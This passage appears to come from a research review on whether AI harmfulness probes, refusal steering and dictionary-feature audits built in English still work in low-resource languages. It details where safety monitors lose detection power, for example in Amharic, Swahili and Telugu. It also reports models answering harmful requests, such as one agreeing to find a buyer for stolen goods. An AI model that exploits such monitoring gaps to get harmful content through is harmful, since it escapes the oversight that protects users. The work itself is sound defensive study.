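Gemma is the best case for this view, because a developer who had a few examples in Swahili could apparently use them for Khmer too. Llama is the worst case, because a detector adjusted on the wrong language did worse than a rule that flagged every prompt, which would have an F1 of 0.70 on the 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts. Neither language family nor script clearly predicted which languages could share examples.

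Choosing a threshold by F1 is also easier than choosing one for a real monitor. In the bell-curve example, the threshold with the best F1 is about 1.46 if harmful and harmless prompts are equally common. It catches 94% of harmful prompts but also flags 7% of harmless ones, which is far too many when nearly all traffic is harmless. A monitor that can flag at most 1% of harmless prompts needs a higher threshold, and setting it reliably takes many more than one or two examples.

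Still, the results do not seem to depend on Google Translate. Aziz and colleagues also tested their detectors on MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts translated by native speakers, and on IndoSafety, which covers Indonesian and related languages and includes risks specific to Indonesia. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful prompts flagged and the share of harmless prompts not flagged. Gemma reached 0.933 on MultiJail and 0.902 on IndoSafety. With one harmful and one harmless example, the best Qwen detector reached 0.893 on IndoSafety and the best Llama detector 0.713. However, the harmless prompts were still translations of Alpaca, so only the harmful prompts were more realistic.

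The repair method uses the detector to decide when the model should refuse. If the detector flags a prompt, the method adds the harmfulness direction to the activations to make the model refuse, and otherwise it removes the direction. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language, refusals of harmful requests in low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. Without any examples from the target language, the method helped Qwen and Gemma but reduced the difference between Llama's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from 26.6 percentage points to 19.0. Adding the examples raised that difference to 41.5.

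The remaining failures had different causes in different models. In Gemma, the detector had missed 93.7% of the harmful requests that still got an answer. In Qwen, it had flagged 67.8% of them, and the model answered despite the added push. This was clearest in Amharic, where the detector flagged 83.6% of harmful requests but Qwen refused only about 32%. The repair fails when the model answers a flagged request, but a monitor could still use the flag to block the request or alert a person.

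### A direction from ten languages is not an English audit

All of these results use a direction averaged over ten high-resource languages, including Russian, Chinese and Japanese. An auditor with only English data would get a different direction, and probably a worse one, because it would keep all the English-specific differences between these particular harmful and harmless prompts, some of which averaging over ten languages cancels out.

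Aziz and colleagues compare the pooled and English directions only in a steering experiment, by removing each from the model. On prompts in high-resource languages, removing the pooled direction reduced refusals more than removing the English one in Qwen and Gemma, and by about as much in Llama. They did not run this comparison in low-resource languages, and they report no AUROC for the English direction in any language. Their paper is good evidence that a multilingual harmfulness direction extends to languages outside the set used to derive it, but they did not test an English-only tool.

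Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, did test an English direction, in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the translations, and they also wrote versions of the harmful prompts adapted to local culture. For each language, the study measured how much of the English gap between harmful and harmless prompts remained along the English direction:

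retained share = (r_en · r_L) / (r_en · r_en)

Here r_en is the difference between the harmful and harmless averages in English, and r_L is the same difference in the other language. The retained share was below 10% in nearly every combination of model and language, and sometimes negative. For translated prompts in Qwen2.5, it was 8.6% in Twi, 1.0% in Hausa, −1.1% in Swahili and −1.2% in Amharic.

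If these figures are right, a new threshold would achieve very little. In the bell-curve example, keeping 10% of the English gap reduces it from 3 to 0.3. With the same spread, the AUROC would be 0.58, which is too low for a monitor to be useful at any threshold.

Swahili in Llama was the exception, with a retained share of 27%. Its scores also shifted as this view predicts. Swahili prompts had negative scores on the English direction, so an English threshold would probably have missed the harmful ones, but these still scored higher on average than the harmless ones. Oppong and colleagues conclude that researchers should examine a language's overall offset separately from the gap between its harmful and harmless prompts. Auditors also need to separate the two, because a new threshold corrects only the offset.

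The two studies are hard to reconcile, since both tested Amharic and Swahili in Qwen2.5 and Llama. The choice of layer is unlikely to explain the conflict in Qwen, where one used layer 15 and the other reports layer 16. The studies also used different prompts, directions and measures. The retained share ignores how widely the scores spread, so a small gap could still separate the prompts if the scores in that language were tightly bunched. Neither study scored the same low-resource prompts with both an English and a pooled direction. That experiment would be easy to run and would probably settle much of the disagreement. Until someone runs it, the case for changing only the threshold is much stronger for detectors built from several languages than for those built from English alone.

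### What happens to confidence scores in other languages

Research on model confidence offers a test of the same idea in far more languages. A model assigns a probability to its answer to a question, and many applications accept the answer only if that probability is above a threshold. These scores measure whether an answer is correct rather than whether a prompt is harmful, but carrying a threshold from English to another language poses the same problem.

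A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers that it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To measure this, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, measured calibration in eight families of models and over 100 languages. On one set of exam questions, Llama 3 had an ECE of 4.6% in English and 23.1% on average in 14 other languages. The direction of the error depended on the model. Llama 3 was underconfident outside English, while Aya was overconfident in every language, English included.

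A single correction for all languages did not help Llama 3. Temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by the same rule, left its average expected calibration error (ECE) at about 23%. Zhou and colleagues then read the confidence from intermediate layers chosen separately for each language and fitted a separate correction for each, which reduced the ECE to 3.1%. This supports the idea that much of the information carries over but needs adjusting for each language.

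However, the ranking of answers was also worse outside English. Llama 3's AUROC for telling correct answers from wrong ones was 0.80 in English and 0.64 in other languages. Choosing layers for each language raised the overall average from 0.64 to 0.73, which a new threshold could not have done. In English, calibration improved up to the final layer, but in most other languages the best-calibrated layers came shortly before it. A layer chosen using English may therefore be the wrong one for other languages, as the results for Bashkir and Tajik also suggested.

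*Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026) reports the closest parallel to a harmfulness probe. They trained a linear probe on activations to predict whether a model's answer was correct, using only French questions, and tested it in five other languages. For Qwen3-8B on one dataset, the AUROC was 0.82 in both French and Spanish, but the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.12 to 0.20. The probe ranked answers equally well in both languages, but its scores were less well calibrated in Spanish, as this view predicts. In Polish, both measures were worse, and the AUROC fell to 0.73. Across languages, ranking declined fairly steadily with linguistic distance from French, but calibration followed no such pattern, so an auditor cannot use the similarity between two languages to work out how far to move a threshold.

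Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, compared accuracy in other languages under an English threshold and under new thresholds for each language. They studied 25 models that choose between fixed options and report a probability for each, a design that developers use to route requests and block harmful ones. At a threshold where 95% of accepted answers were correct in English, an average of 92.6% were correct in 13 other languages. In Tamil the figure was 90.0%, which is double the English error rate. New thresholds based on 50 labelled examples per language raised the average to 93.7%, and 200 examples raised it to 94.7%.

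The new thresholds restored accuracy by excluding more answers. With thresholds strict enough to keep 95% of accepted answers correct, the models accepted 85% of their answers in English, but an average of 73% in the other languages and 60% in Tamil. Du and colleagues attribute part of this drop to weaker ranking, with AUROC falling from 0.895 in English to 0.853 in Tamil.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues found the same thing in three commercial systems they tested in 51 languages (*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, 2026). With a confidence threshold of 0.9, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna automatically handled 59% of requests in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. It correctly understood a question about the time in all three languages, but its confidence was 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese. Its expected calibration error (ECE) in every language was within 1.8 points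 of the English figure, so a standard calibration report would not have revealed the problem.

Yao and colleagues then gave each language its own threshold, chosen so that about 5% of the automatic decisions would be wrong. The systems still handled 17 to 19 percentage points more requests in English than in the other languages on average. Similarly, a harm monitor with thresholds that hold false alarms at 1% in every language could still have a lower detection rate in Javanese than in English.

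## The view that the signal itself weakens in low-resource languages

A new threshold only helps if harmful prompts still score above harmless ones. Balani and Panda argue that in low-resource languages they often do not. In the equation h = m_L + y·g_L·v_L + e, this could happen in two ways. The gap g_L could become small relative to the spread of e, so that the model itself barely distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Or the gap could stay large while the direction v_L moves away from the English one, so that an English tool misses a distinction the model still makes. Balani and Panda conclude that the model's representation of harm degrades, but their experiment cannot distinguish between these cases.

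### Easy and hard negatives

Much of the dispute is about negatives, the harmless prompts in a test. Aziz and colleagues took all their negatives from Alpaca, which makes them easy. Everyday instructions differ from harmful requests in topic, vocabulary and often length, so a probe can separate the two without detecting harm.

Hard negatives are harmless prompts worded much like harmful ones. The usual English source is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a test suite written to catch models that refuse too much. It has 250 safe questions of ten types, including questions about how to kill a Python process and where to buy a can of coke. For contrast, it also has 200 unsafe questions made by slightly editing the safe ones, for example by replacing the Python process with a person.

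A probe can fail on hard negatives even in English. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) computed harmfulness directions for five open models from AdvBench (a list of harmful instructions) and Alpaca. AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad English test, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on 70 pairs that each matched a harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. (Balani and Panda quote a lower range, 0.590 to 0.690, which may come from an earlier version of the paper.) With the original thresholds, the detectors flagged at least 94% of the harmful requests in the pairs, but also 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

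The models did represent the difference. When Schwarz trained classifiers on matched pairs from three of the models, AUROC on held-out pairs rose to between 0.980 and 0.995. The earlier detectors had failed because of the examples used to build them. A language model wrote the pairs and Schwarz alone labelled them, but an automated judge agreed with 94% of the labels.

### English-trained probes in nine languages

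Balani and Panda tested whether the choice of negatives matters more in some languages than in others. They trained one English probe on AdvBench and Alpaca and another on the two halves of XSTest. They then translated the prompts into nine languages with NLLB-200, an open translation model, and scored the translations with the same probes, without retraining them. The table gives the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B, along with the resource level the study assigned to each language.

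| Language | Resource level | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | source | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | high | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | high | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | high | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | mid | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | mid | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
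| Hindi | mid | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | low | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | low | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | low | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

The results with easy negatives partly support the threshold view and add evidence it lacked. Aziz and colleagues had tested only directions built from ten languages, but here a probe trained on English alone did about as well, even in Amharic.

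With hard negatives, the probes still worked well in the high-resource languages and did much worse in the low-resource ones. On Qwen, the average drop from easy to hard negatives was 0.017 in high-resource languages, 0.042 in mid-resource ones and 0.276 in low-resource ones. In Amharic, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.496 to 0.601, so the probe may have done no better than chance.

These drops matter more for a working monitor than the AUROCs suggest. If scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal spread, and each language has its own threshold set for a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%, the Qwen figures imply detection rates of about 87% in French, 41% in Hindi, 11% in Swahili and 2% in Amharic. The Hindi monitor would miss more than half of the harmful prompts even with an AUROC of 0.931.

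### Translation quality and tokens per word

Bad translations could produce the same pattern, since translation models are also worse in low-resource languages. To check this, Balani and Panda translated the hard prompts back into English and compared them with the originals using chrF, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short character sequences two texts share. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68, but AUROC on Qwen fell by 0.208 in Telugu, compared with 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Translation quality, at least as chrF measures it, does not explain why the drop was so much larger in Telugu.

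They also computed a partial correlation, which measures how closely two quantities move together once a third is held constant. With t for resource level, d for the AUROC drop and c for chrF, it is

r(t,d | c) = (r_td − r_tc·r_cd) / √((1 − r_tc²)(1 − r_cd²))

If high, mid and low count as 1, 2 and 3, the Qwen figures give r_td = 0.81, r_tc = −0.58 and r_cd = −0.75. The partial correlation is then

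(0.81 − 0.58 × 0.75) / √((1 − 0.58²)(1 − 0.75²)) ≈ 0.70

Languages with fewer resources still tended to have larger drops after controlling for chrF, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper's p-values of 0.038 for Qwen and 0.032 for Aya match a test with seven degrees of freedom, which ignores the control variable. The standard test has six degrees of freedom and gives p-values of about 0.056 and 0.049.

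The second control was the number of tokens per English word, since tokenizers split some languages into many fragments, as Harrasse and colleagues saw in Arabic. On Qwen, the average ranged from 1.07 in Mandarin to 8.19 in Telugu. Languages with more tokens per word tended to have larger drops, with a correlation of 0.59 on Qwen and 0.72 on Aya.

Once both controls are included, the resource-level effect is no longer statistically significant on either model, with the partial correlation falling to 0.28 on Qwen and 0.42 on Aya. The number of tokens is not significant either after controlling for the other two. Nine languages are too few to separate three quantities that mostly rise and fall together. Tokens are not the whole explanation, though, because Qwen uses slightly more of them per word in Hindi than in Amharic (5.34 against 5.16), yet the drop was only 0.069 in Hindi, compared with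 0.416 in Amharic.

An auditor therefore cannot treat a language's resource level as the cause. The evidence is stronger that an English probe did much worse in three particular languages on both models.

### Problems with the comparison

The easy and hard tests use different harmful prompts, though Balani and Panda write that the tests differ only in how closely wording tracks meaning. One test takes its harmful prompts from AdvBench and the other from XSTest. This could account for part of the drop, because AdvBench consists of blunt instructions, while an unsafe XSTest question may depend on a single word.

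The two tests also used different layers, because the researchers chose the layer where the probe did best in English for each test. On Qwen, this was layer 13 for easy negatives and layer 23 for hard ones. On Aya, it was layers 3 and 20. A layer chosen in English may be a poor choice for Amharic, as the refusal results for Bashkir and Tajik suggested. The study recorded activations at every layer, so the researchers could report both tests at the same layer. With easy negatives, the English AUROC rounds to 1.000 on both models, which suggests that tiny differences decided the choice of layer.

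The paper also misdescribes XSTest. It calls the 200 contrast prompts "safe requests deliberately written to resemble unsafe ones" and uses them as the harmful class, but Röttger and colleagues wrote them to be unsafe. If the description were right, both classes would be harmless and the AUROC would not measure anything about harm. The class sizes exactly match XSTest's unsafe and safe sets, so the experiment's labels were probably correct and the description wrong. A quick check of the labels would settle this.

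Machine translation is a bigger concern for these prompts than for most. Fifty of the 250 safe questions rely on a word with two meanings or a figure of speech, such as killing time at an airport. Translated word for word into Telugu, "killing time" may mean nothing or may sound violent. The back-translation check could miss this, because a literal translation can return to English almost unchanged and so score well on chrF. Other safe questions depend on knowing that Jason Bourne is fictional or that GTA 4 is a game. A model that lacks this knowledge in Amharic would fail the test, and a monitor would raise false alarms, but the cause would be the missing knowledge rather than the model's representation of harm as such.

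The confidence interval for Telugu, 0.666 to 0.899, is also nearly three times as wide as one would expect from 450 prompts, and the paper does not explain why.

The Swahili and Amharic results are still hard to dismiss, since the drops are large and similar on two models. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of hard negatives. XSTest may not be very hard, at least in English, where the probes still reached 0.997. Schwarz's pairs were much harder for detectors built on easy examples, but they were all in English. The high-resource languages could have gaps that XSTest is too easy to reveal.

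### A small English component in four African languages

Oppong and colleagues used a geometric measure to study the question in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. The measure, called the retained share, is (r_en · r_L) / (r_en · r_en), where r_en and r_L are the differences between the harmful and harmless averages in English and in the other language. For translated prompts in Mistral-7B, the English difference had a dot product of 4.702 with itself and 0.173 with the Twi difference, giving a retained share of 3.7%.

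This number combines two things, which are easier to interpret apart:

retained share = cos θ · ‖r_L‖ / ‖r_en‖

Here θ is the angle between the two differences. For Twi in Mistral, the cosine is 0.076 and the ratio of lengths is 0.48. For Swahili in Llama, where the retained share was 27%, the cosine is 0.46 and the ratio is 0.59. In both cases the difference between the averages was about half as long as in English, so the two results differ mainly in its direction. Across all the models and languages, the lengths were between 28% and 60% of the English ones, while most of the cosines were close to zero. The low retained shares therefore mostly reflect a change in the direction of the difference, and to a lesser extent its shorter length.

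The choice of harmless prompts may account for some of that change. Oppong and colleagues took the harmless English prompts from a prompt-safety dataset, the harmless Twi text from a collection of parallel sentences, and the harmless prompts for the other two languages from multilingual instruction datasets. Each difference therefore also reflects how the datasets differ, and there is no reason for those effects to point the same way in every language. Translating one set of harmless prompts into all four languages would have avoided the problem.

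Testing a high-resource language such as German would have shown how much the datasets matter. The researchers write that no suitable control language exists for models of this size, because no such model has explicit safety training in African languages. But Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B refused 87.2% of harmful requests in German, almost as many as in English. If German prompts assembled from mixed sources also retained less than 10%, the method would be at fault.

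The comparison between literal and culturally adapted prompts has a similar weakness. Within each language, both kinds of prompt gave almost the same direction, with cosines between 0.95 and 0.996. However, the researchers subtracted the same average for harmless prompts from both, which makes the directions more alike than the prompts themselves may be.

Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models encode harmful concepts without connecting them to their safety mechanisms, which is close to what Aziz and colleagues argue. In one example from Oppong and colleagues, Mistral agreed, in Swahili, to find a buyer for stolen goods. They write in the main text that the model clearly understood the request, but according to the note beside the example, it failed to understand one version and had limited understanding of the other.

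### Why a small projection need not mean poor separation

The retained share describes only how the averages differ, so we can't infer from it how well a probe would work. Suppose an activation has just two numbers. The first reflects the type of text, with a standard deviation of 5, and the second reflects harm, with a standard deviation of 0.25.

In English, harmful prompts average 10 higher than harmless ones on the first number, because the two sets came from different datasets, and 1 higher on the second. In another language, they are equal on the first number and again 1 higher on the second. The retained share is

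(10 × 0 + 1 × 1) / (10² + 1²) = 1/101 ≈ 1%

If an auditor scores prompts in the second language along the English difference, the noise in the first number obscures the signal in the second, and the AUROC is 0.51. A probe can instead weight each number by its English gap divided by its variance, which gives weights of 0.4 and 16. These weights come entirely from English data, yet they give an AUROC of 0.99 in the second language.

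The same effect may explain why two studies of Qwen2.5-7B conflict, although the model's activations have thousands of numbers. Oppong and colleagues found retained shares of about −1% for both Amharic and Swahili, while Balani and Panda's English-trained logistic regression reached 0.977 and 0.991 in those languages with easy negatives. Balani and Panda rescaled each number by its spread before fitting the probe, whereas the retained share gives the most weight to the numbers with the largest differences. The two studies also used different prompts and layers, so this is only one possible explanation.

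Harmfulness directions can differ a lot even within one language. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) computed two directions at the same layer, one from the last token and the other from the maximum value across the prompt's tokens. They were 73° apart, and their cosine of 0.29 is lower than the one between English and Swahili in Llama. Yet every supervised detector in the study had an AUROC above 0.96, so a low cosine alone is not good evidence that a model has lost the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts.

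Oppong and colleagues saw a hint of the same thing. In Mistral, their English probe gave harmful Swahili prompts fairly high probabilities of being unsafe, although the Swahili difference pointed slightly away from the English one. But they report only the average probability for harmful prompts, not harmless ones, so the probe might have rated all Swahili text as unsafe.

### Failed transfer or absent signal

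When a probe trained on English fails on Swahili, the natural next step is to train one on Swahili. If the Swahili probe works, the model represents the property and the English probe failed to transfer. If the Swahili probe also fails, the signal may be absent.

Neither Balani and Panda nor Oppong and colleagues trained a harmfulness probe in the target language. Balani and Panda suggest adding the English direction to the model's activations and treating any recovery as a sign that the signal was merely weak. A probe trained in the target language would be a more direct test, since steering can work even if the direction doesn't separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues computed directions in the target language, which improved with more labelled examples, but only with easy negatives.

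Research on false answers shows how misleading an English probe can be. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks on the internals of four models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to predict whether an answer was wrong. The table gives the average AUROC for questions about capital cities. The English-trained figures are calculated from the percentage losses the study reports.

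| Language | Trained in the same language | Trained on English | Trained on all five languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.70 | about 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Bengali | 0.71 | about 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Urdu | 0.70 | about 0.52 | 0.67 |

The models carried a fair amount of information about their own errors in Urdu, and adding local examples to the detector's training data recovered nearly all of it. An auditor who had only the English-trained detector would have concluded that the models carried almost none. Datta and colleagues read the final layer, which may have made transfer harder than in the middle layers.

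Balani and Panda cite this study as evidence that detectors can still work in low-resource languages, but the detectors that did were trained in those languages. Detectors trained in English with no examples from the target language, as in Balani and Panda's own set-up, did badly. If the same is true for harmfulness, their Swahili result could mean that the detector failed to transfer from English, and the model's representation of harm could be largely intact.

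Local probes sometimes fail, which makes transfer results hard to interpret. In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) trained probes in 17 languages to recognise subject-verb agreement errors. Transfer was worse between less similar languages, with a correlation of −0.66. But in Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, probes did no better than chance even in the language they were trained on. Excluding those four weakened the correlation to −0.47. They were also among the languages least like the rest, so Rahbar could not tell how much of the original pattern came from the failed probes.

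A failed local probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because an auditor can show that a signal exists by finding it once but would have to search many layers and positions before concluding that it was absent. Rahbar's probes read one layer at one position in the sentence, and the information might have been elsewhere. Li and colleagues' truth probes in Hindi and Tamil, which also failed after training in the language itself, have the same limit. Turkish and Arabic have plenty of text on the web, so a lack of training data is not the obvious reason that Rahbar's probes failed in those languages.

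The best available evidence on harmful requests comes from *Minionese*, in which Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) found that probes trained in the language itself stay accurate except in the lowest-resource languages, such as Yoruba and Zulu. English-trained probes may therefore fail in many languages because they don't transfer, and in a few because the signal is weak or missing.

### An experiment to decide between the two views

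The threshold view and the weakening view have hardly been tested against each other. Aziz and colleagues used easy negatives and directions from ten languages. Balani and Panda used harder negatives and English probes, and changed the layer and the harmful prompts as well. A fair comparison would need four things:

1. Native speakers write pairs of harmful and harmless requests in each language, on the same topic and in similar wording, so that no pair depends on an English pun.
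2. Researchers train one probe on English pairs and another on pairs in the target language, with the same number of examples.
3. They compare both probes at the same layer, on pairs that neither has seen, and keep the two halves of each pair together when they divide the data.
4. They repeat the test with easy negatives and the same harmful prompts, so that only the harmless half changes.

The results would separate the explanations.

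| English-trained probe | Locally trained probe | Most likely explanation | What an auditor could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| High AUROC | High AUROC | The signal carries over | Set a threshold for the language |
| Low AUROC | High AUROC | The English probe fails to transfer | Train on local examples |
| Low AUROC | Low AUROC | The signal is weak or absent at that layer | Try other layers, or monitor in another way |

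If hard negatives produce the first result in most low-resource languages, Aziz and colleagues are right that an English monitor mainly needs a new threshold. The third result would support Balani and Panda's claim about the representation itself. The second would mean that both groups are partly wrong, because the model would still represent harm but a new threshold could not repair the monitor.

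The experiment could be small. With 200 test pairs in a language, the margin of error on an AUROC near 0.8 is about 0.04, enough to tell 0.79 from 0.98. Oppong and colleagues already have harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili that native speakers corrected and adapted, so the experiment mainly needs a matching harmless prompt for each one.

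## What an audit by dictionary features shows about other languages

An auditor who does not know what might be wrong with a model can use dictionary features instead of a probe, since any of the thousands of features in a dictionary may be active. But researchers usually build these dictionaries from mostly English text, so it is often unclear what an inactive feature means when the prompt is in another language.

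### How the audit works

An audit of this kind usually has four steps:

1. Run test prompts through the model and record the activations at one or more layers.
2. Pass each activation through the sparse autoencoder, which returns a short list of active features.
3. Read the labels of those features and infer what the model is computing.
4. Switch off or strengthen any suspicious features to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

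The third step depends on the labels, which can be very brief. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionary features, lists one feature in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as "Russian". A language model wrote that label, and an auditor would still have to check whether the feature responds to the Russian language, to Russia, or to Russian names in English text.

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues measured how well such labels work in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025). They had GPT-4.1 label 540 features of Llama 3.2 1B from the 40 examples that activated each feature most strongly. A language model then used the labels to predict whether each feature would be active in new examples. When it predicted that a feature would be active, it was right 85% of the time, but it found only 64% of the cases where a feature was active.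 Andrylie and colleagues attribute the misses to the focus on the strongest examples, which may come from only one or a few languages.

Some of their own labels show how misleading this can be. They labelled one Korean feature as about King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet. But they had selected only features active in at least 98% of the examples in some language, so this feature must also be active in almost all ordinary Korean text. An auditor who trusted the label would wrongly conclude that the model was representing King Sejong or the alphabet's invention in almost all of that text.

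Inactive features are even harder to interpret. If a feature labelled "deception" stays at zero on 10,000 prompts, the auditor can conclude that the model was not representing deception only if that feature represents the concept in every language tested and activates strongly enough to be detected.

### The concept may be carried by other features

A model could use one feature to represent harmful requests in English and another for those in Hindi. An auditor who monitored only the English feature would miss harmful requests in Hindi, even if the model detected them.

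Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, looked for the features that best predict harmful answers in English, Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi. They took questions about risky uses of technology from an English dataset and translated them into the other seven languages with Google Translate. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B answered the questions, and three language models voted on whether each answer was harmful.

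For every layer and language, Upadhyaya and Sikdar then computed the mutual information between each feature's strength s at the end of the prompt and the label y of the answer:

I(s; y) = Σ p(s, y) log [p(s, y) / (p(s) p(y))]

This is zero if the feature's strength carries no information about the answer. They called a feature a harm feature if it was stronger before harmful answers and a harmless feature if it was stronger before harmless ones, and kept the top five of each kind. They compared the lists for two languages using the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either:

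J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two lists of five share one feature, they contain nine different features, so the overlap is 1/9, or 0.11. Sharing two features gives 0.25, three gives 0.43 and four gives 0.67. The table shows averages over the last third of each model's layers, where the features usually predicted the answers best.

| Model | Highest overlap between English and another language | Example of a pair with more overlap |
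|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.033 | Hindi and Indonesian, 0.144 (harmless features) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.125 | Arabic and Russian, 0.515 (harm features) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.042 | Indonesian and Chinese, 0.299 (harm features) |

English shared the fewest features with the other languages in all three models. An average overlap of 0.033 across Llama's ten late layers would result from one shared feature in three layers and none in the other seven. In Qwen, Arabic and Russian shared between three and four of their five features in a typical layer.

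Two different features can point in nearly the same direction, which would make the low overlap matter less. To check for this, Upadhyaya and Sikdar used cosine similarity to match each feature on one list with the most similar feature on the other. In Qwen's late layers, the average similarity between the harm features of English and any other language was at most 0.25, compared with 0.68 between Arabic and Russian. So the English features mostly had no close equivalents on the other lists.

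The low figures for Llama and Gemma are compatible with a lot of sharing between languages. A feature missing from Arabic's top five could be sixth on the list and respond to Arabic prompts almost as well as to English ones. Suppose English and Arabic share 50 features that predict harmful answers equally well, so that chance decides which five rank highest in each language. The two top-five lists would then have an average overlap of only about 0.06.

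This does not explain why English stands out in Qwen, where pairs of other languages overlap much more. One possible reason is that the English questions were the originals and the others were all machine translations, which may share oddities. The models also behave differently in English. On a second set of harmful prompts, Llama gave harmful answers to 12% in English, 21% in Arabic and 29% in Chinese. The best predictors of a harmful answer may therefore differ between languages even if the model detects harmful requests in the same way.

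A better test would take the top five features for English and measure how well they predict harmful answers in Arabic. Upadhyaya and Sikdar's data should be enough to do this. Repeating the analysis with harmful and harmless prompts instead of answers would be even more useful for a monitor. None of the eight languages is very low-resource (Hindi has the smallest share of the web), so we cannot learn from the study what happens in Yoruba or Tajik.

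In Llama and Gemma, languages shared the most safety features in the middle layers, but the features predicted answers best in the late layers. An auditor who picks the layer with the clearest English signal may therefore pick one where that signal is less likely to be shared with other languages.

### Harm features that also control the language

Some harm features seem to be closely tied to the language of the text. In Qwen, Hindi's harm features had unusually similar directions to the features that identify text as Hindi, with an average cosine of 0.57 in the late layers. When Upadhyaya and Sikdar switched off the five harm features at one layer, harmful answers in Hindi fell from 50.9% to 19.6%. But Qwen also wrote less of its output in Hindi, and only 79% of its answers were fully fluent.

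Some of that improvement may not be real, because the judges were told to count incoherent answers as harmless. Damaging Qwen's Hindi would therefore have lowered the harm rate by itself. In Gemma, where harm and language features were nearly separate, 95% of answers stayed fluent and harmful answers fell only from 10.9% to 7.5%.

The same instruction affects the lists of harmless features. In a language a model handles badly, a "harmless" feature might predict a confused answer rather than a refusal. An auditor who used that feature as a sign of safety would repeat the mistake of counting failures to answer as refusals.

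### Features that respond more weakly outside English

Even when two languages share a feature, it may respond less in one of them. Sin, Huseynov and Zhang (2025), in *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ten languages in Gemma-2-2B. For each feature they took the English phrases that activated it most, machine-translated them into nine languages, and computed the gap between the average activation in high-resource languages and in the others:

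gap = 100 × (A_high − A_low) / A_high

The lower-resource group consisted of Indonesian, Catalan, Marathi, Malayalam and Hindi. Its activations were 26.3% lower at layer 6, where the gap was largest, and still 19.9% lower at layer 25.

A gap of this size can reduce a feature's value to zero, because the dictionaries for Gemma zero out any value below a learned threshold. If a feature has a threshold of 8 and an English phrase brings it to 9, a Hindi translation that activates it 20% less brings it to 7.2, which the dictionary sets to zero. Sin and colleagues report averages, so a 20% gap could mean that every phrase activates its feature a bit less or, which would be much worse for an audit, that one phrase in five does not activate it at all.

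The gap is harder to interpret because the phrases were all chosen to score within 20% of their feature's maximum in English, so even a good paraphrase would probably have scored lower. This should affect all the translated languages, but it would inflate the gap if English was in the high-resource group, which the paper leaves unclear. Worse translations into Malayalam or Marathi could also explain some of the gap. On the other hand, ordinary English phrases start closer to the threshold than these did, so a similar drop would push more of them to zero.

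Weak activation is also poor evidence of how well a model understands a language. Sin and colleagues retrained the model to bring activations in other languages closer to the English ones. Activations in Malayalam rose by 88%, but accuracy on a set of science questions rose by only 1.4 percentage points, from about 26%.

### The dictionary may not capture the concept

A dictionary never reproduces an activation exactly. The activation h is the sum of the rebuilt version ĥ and a remainder r:

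h = ĥ + r

Anything the model stores in r is invisible to an audit by features. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, measured how much of the activation the dictionaries recovered on translation tasks in many languages:

fidelity = 1 − ‖ĥ − h‖ / ‖h‖

Across layers, the fidelity ranged from 0.90 to 0.96 for Gemma-3-4B, 0.45 to 0.73 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.26 to 0.55 for Llama-3.1-8B. So in Llama, the remainder was 45% to 74% as long as the activation itself. A feature that stays at zero is very weak evidence when the dictionary leaves out that much.

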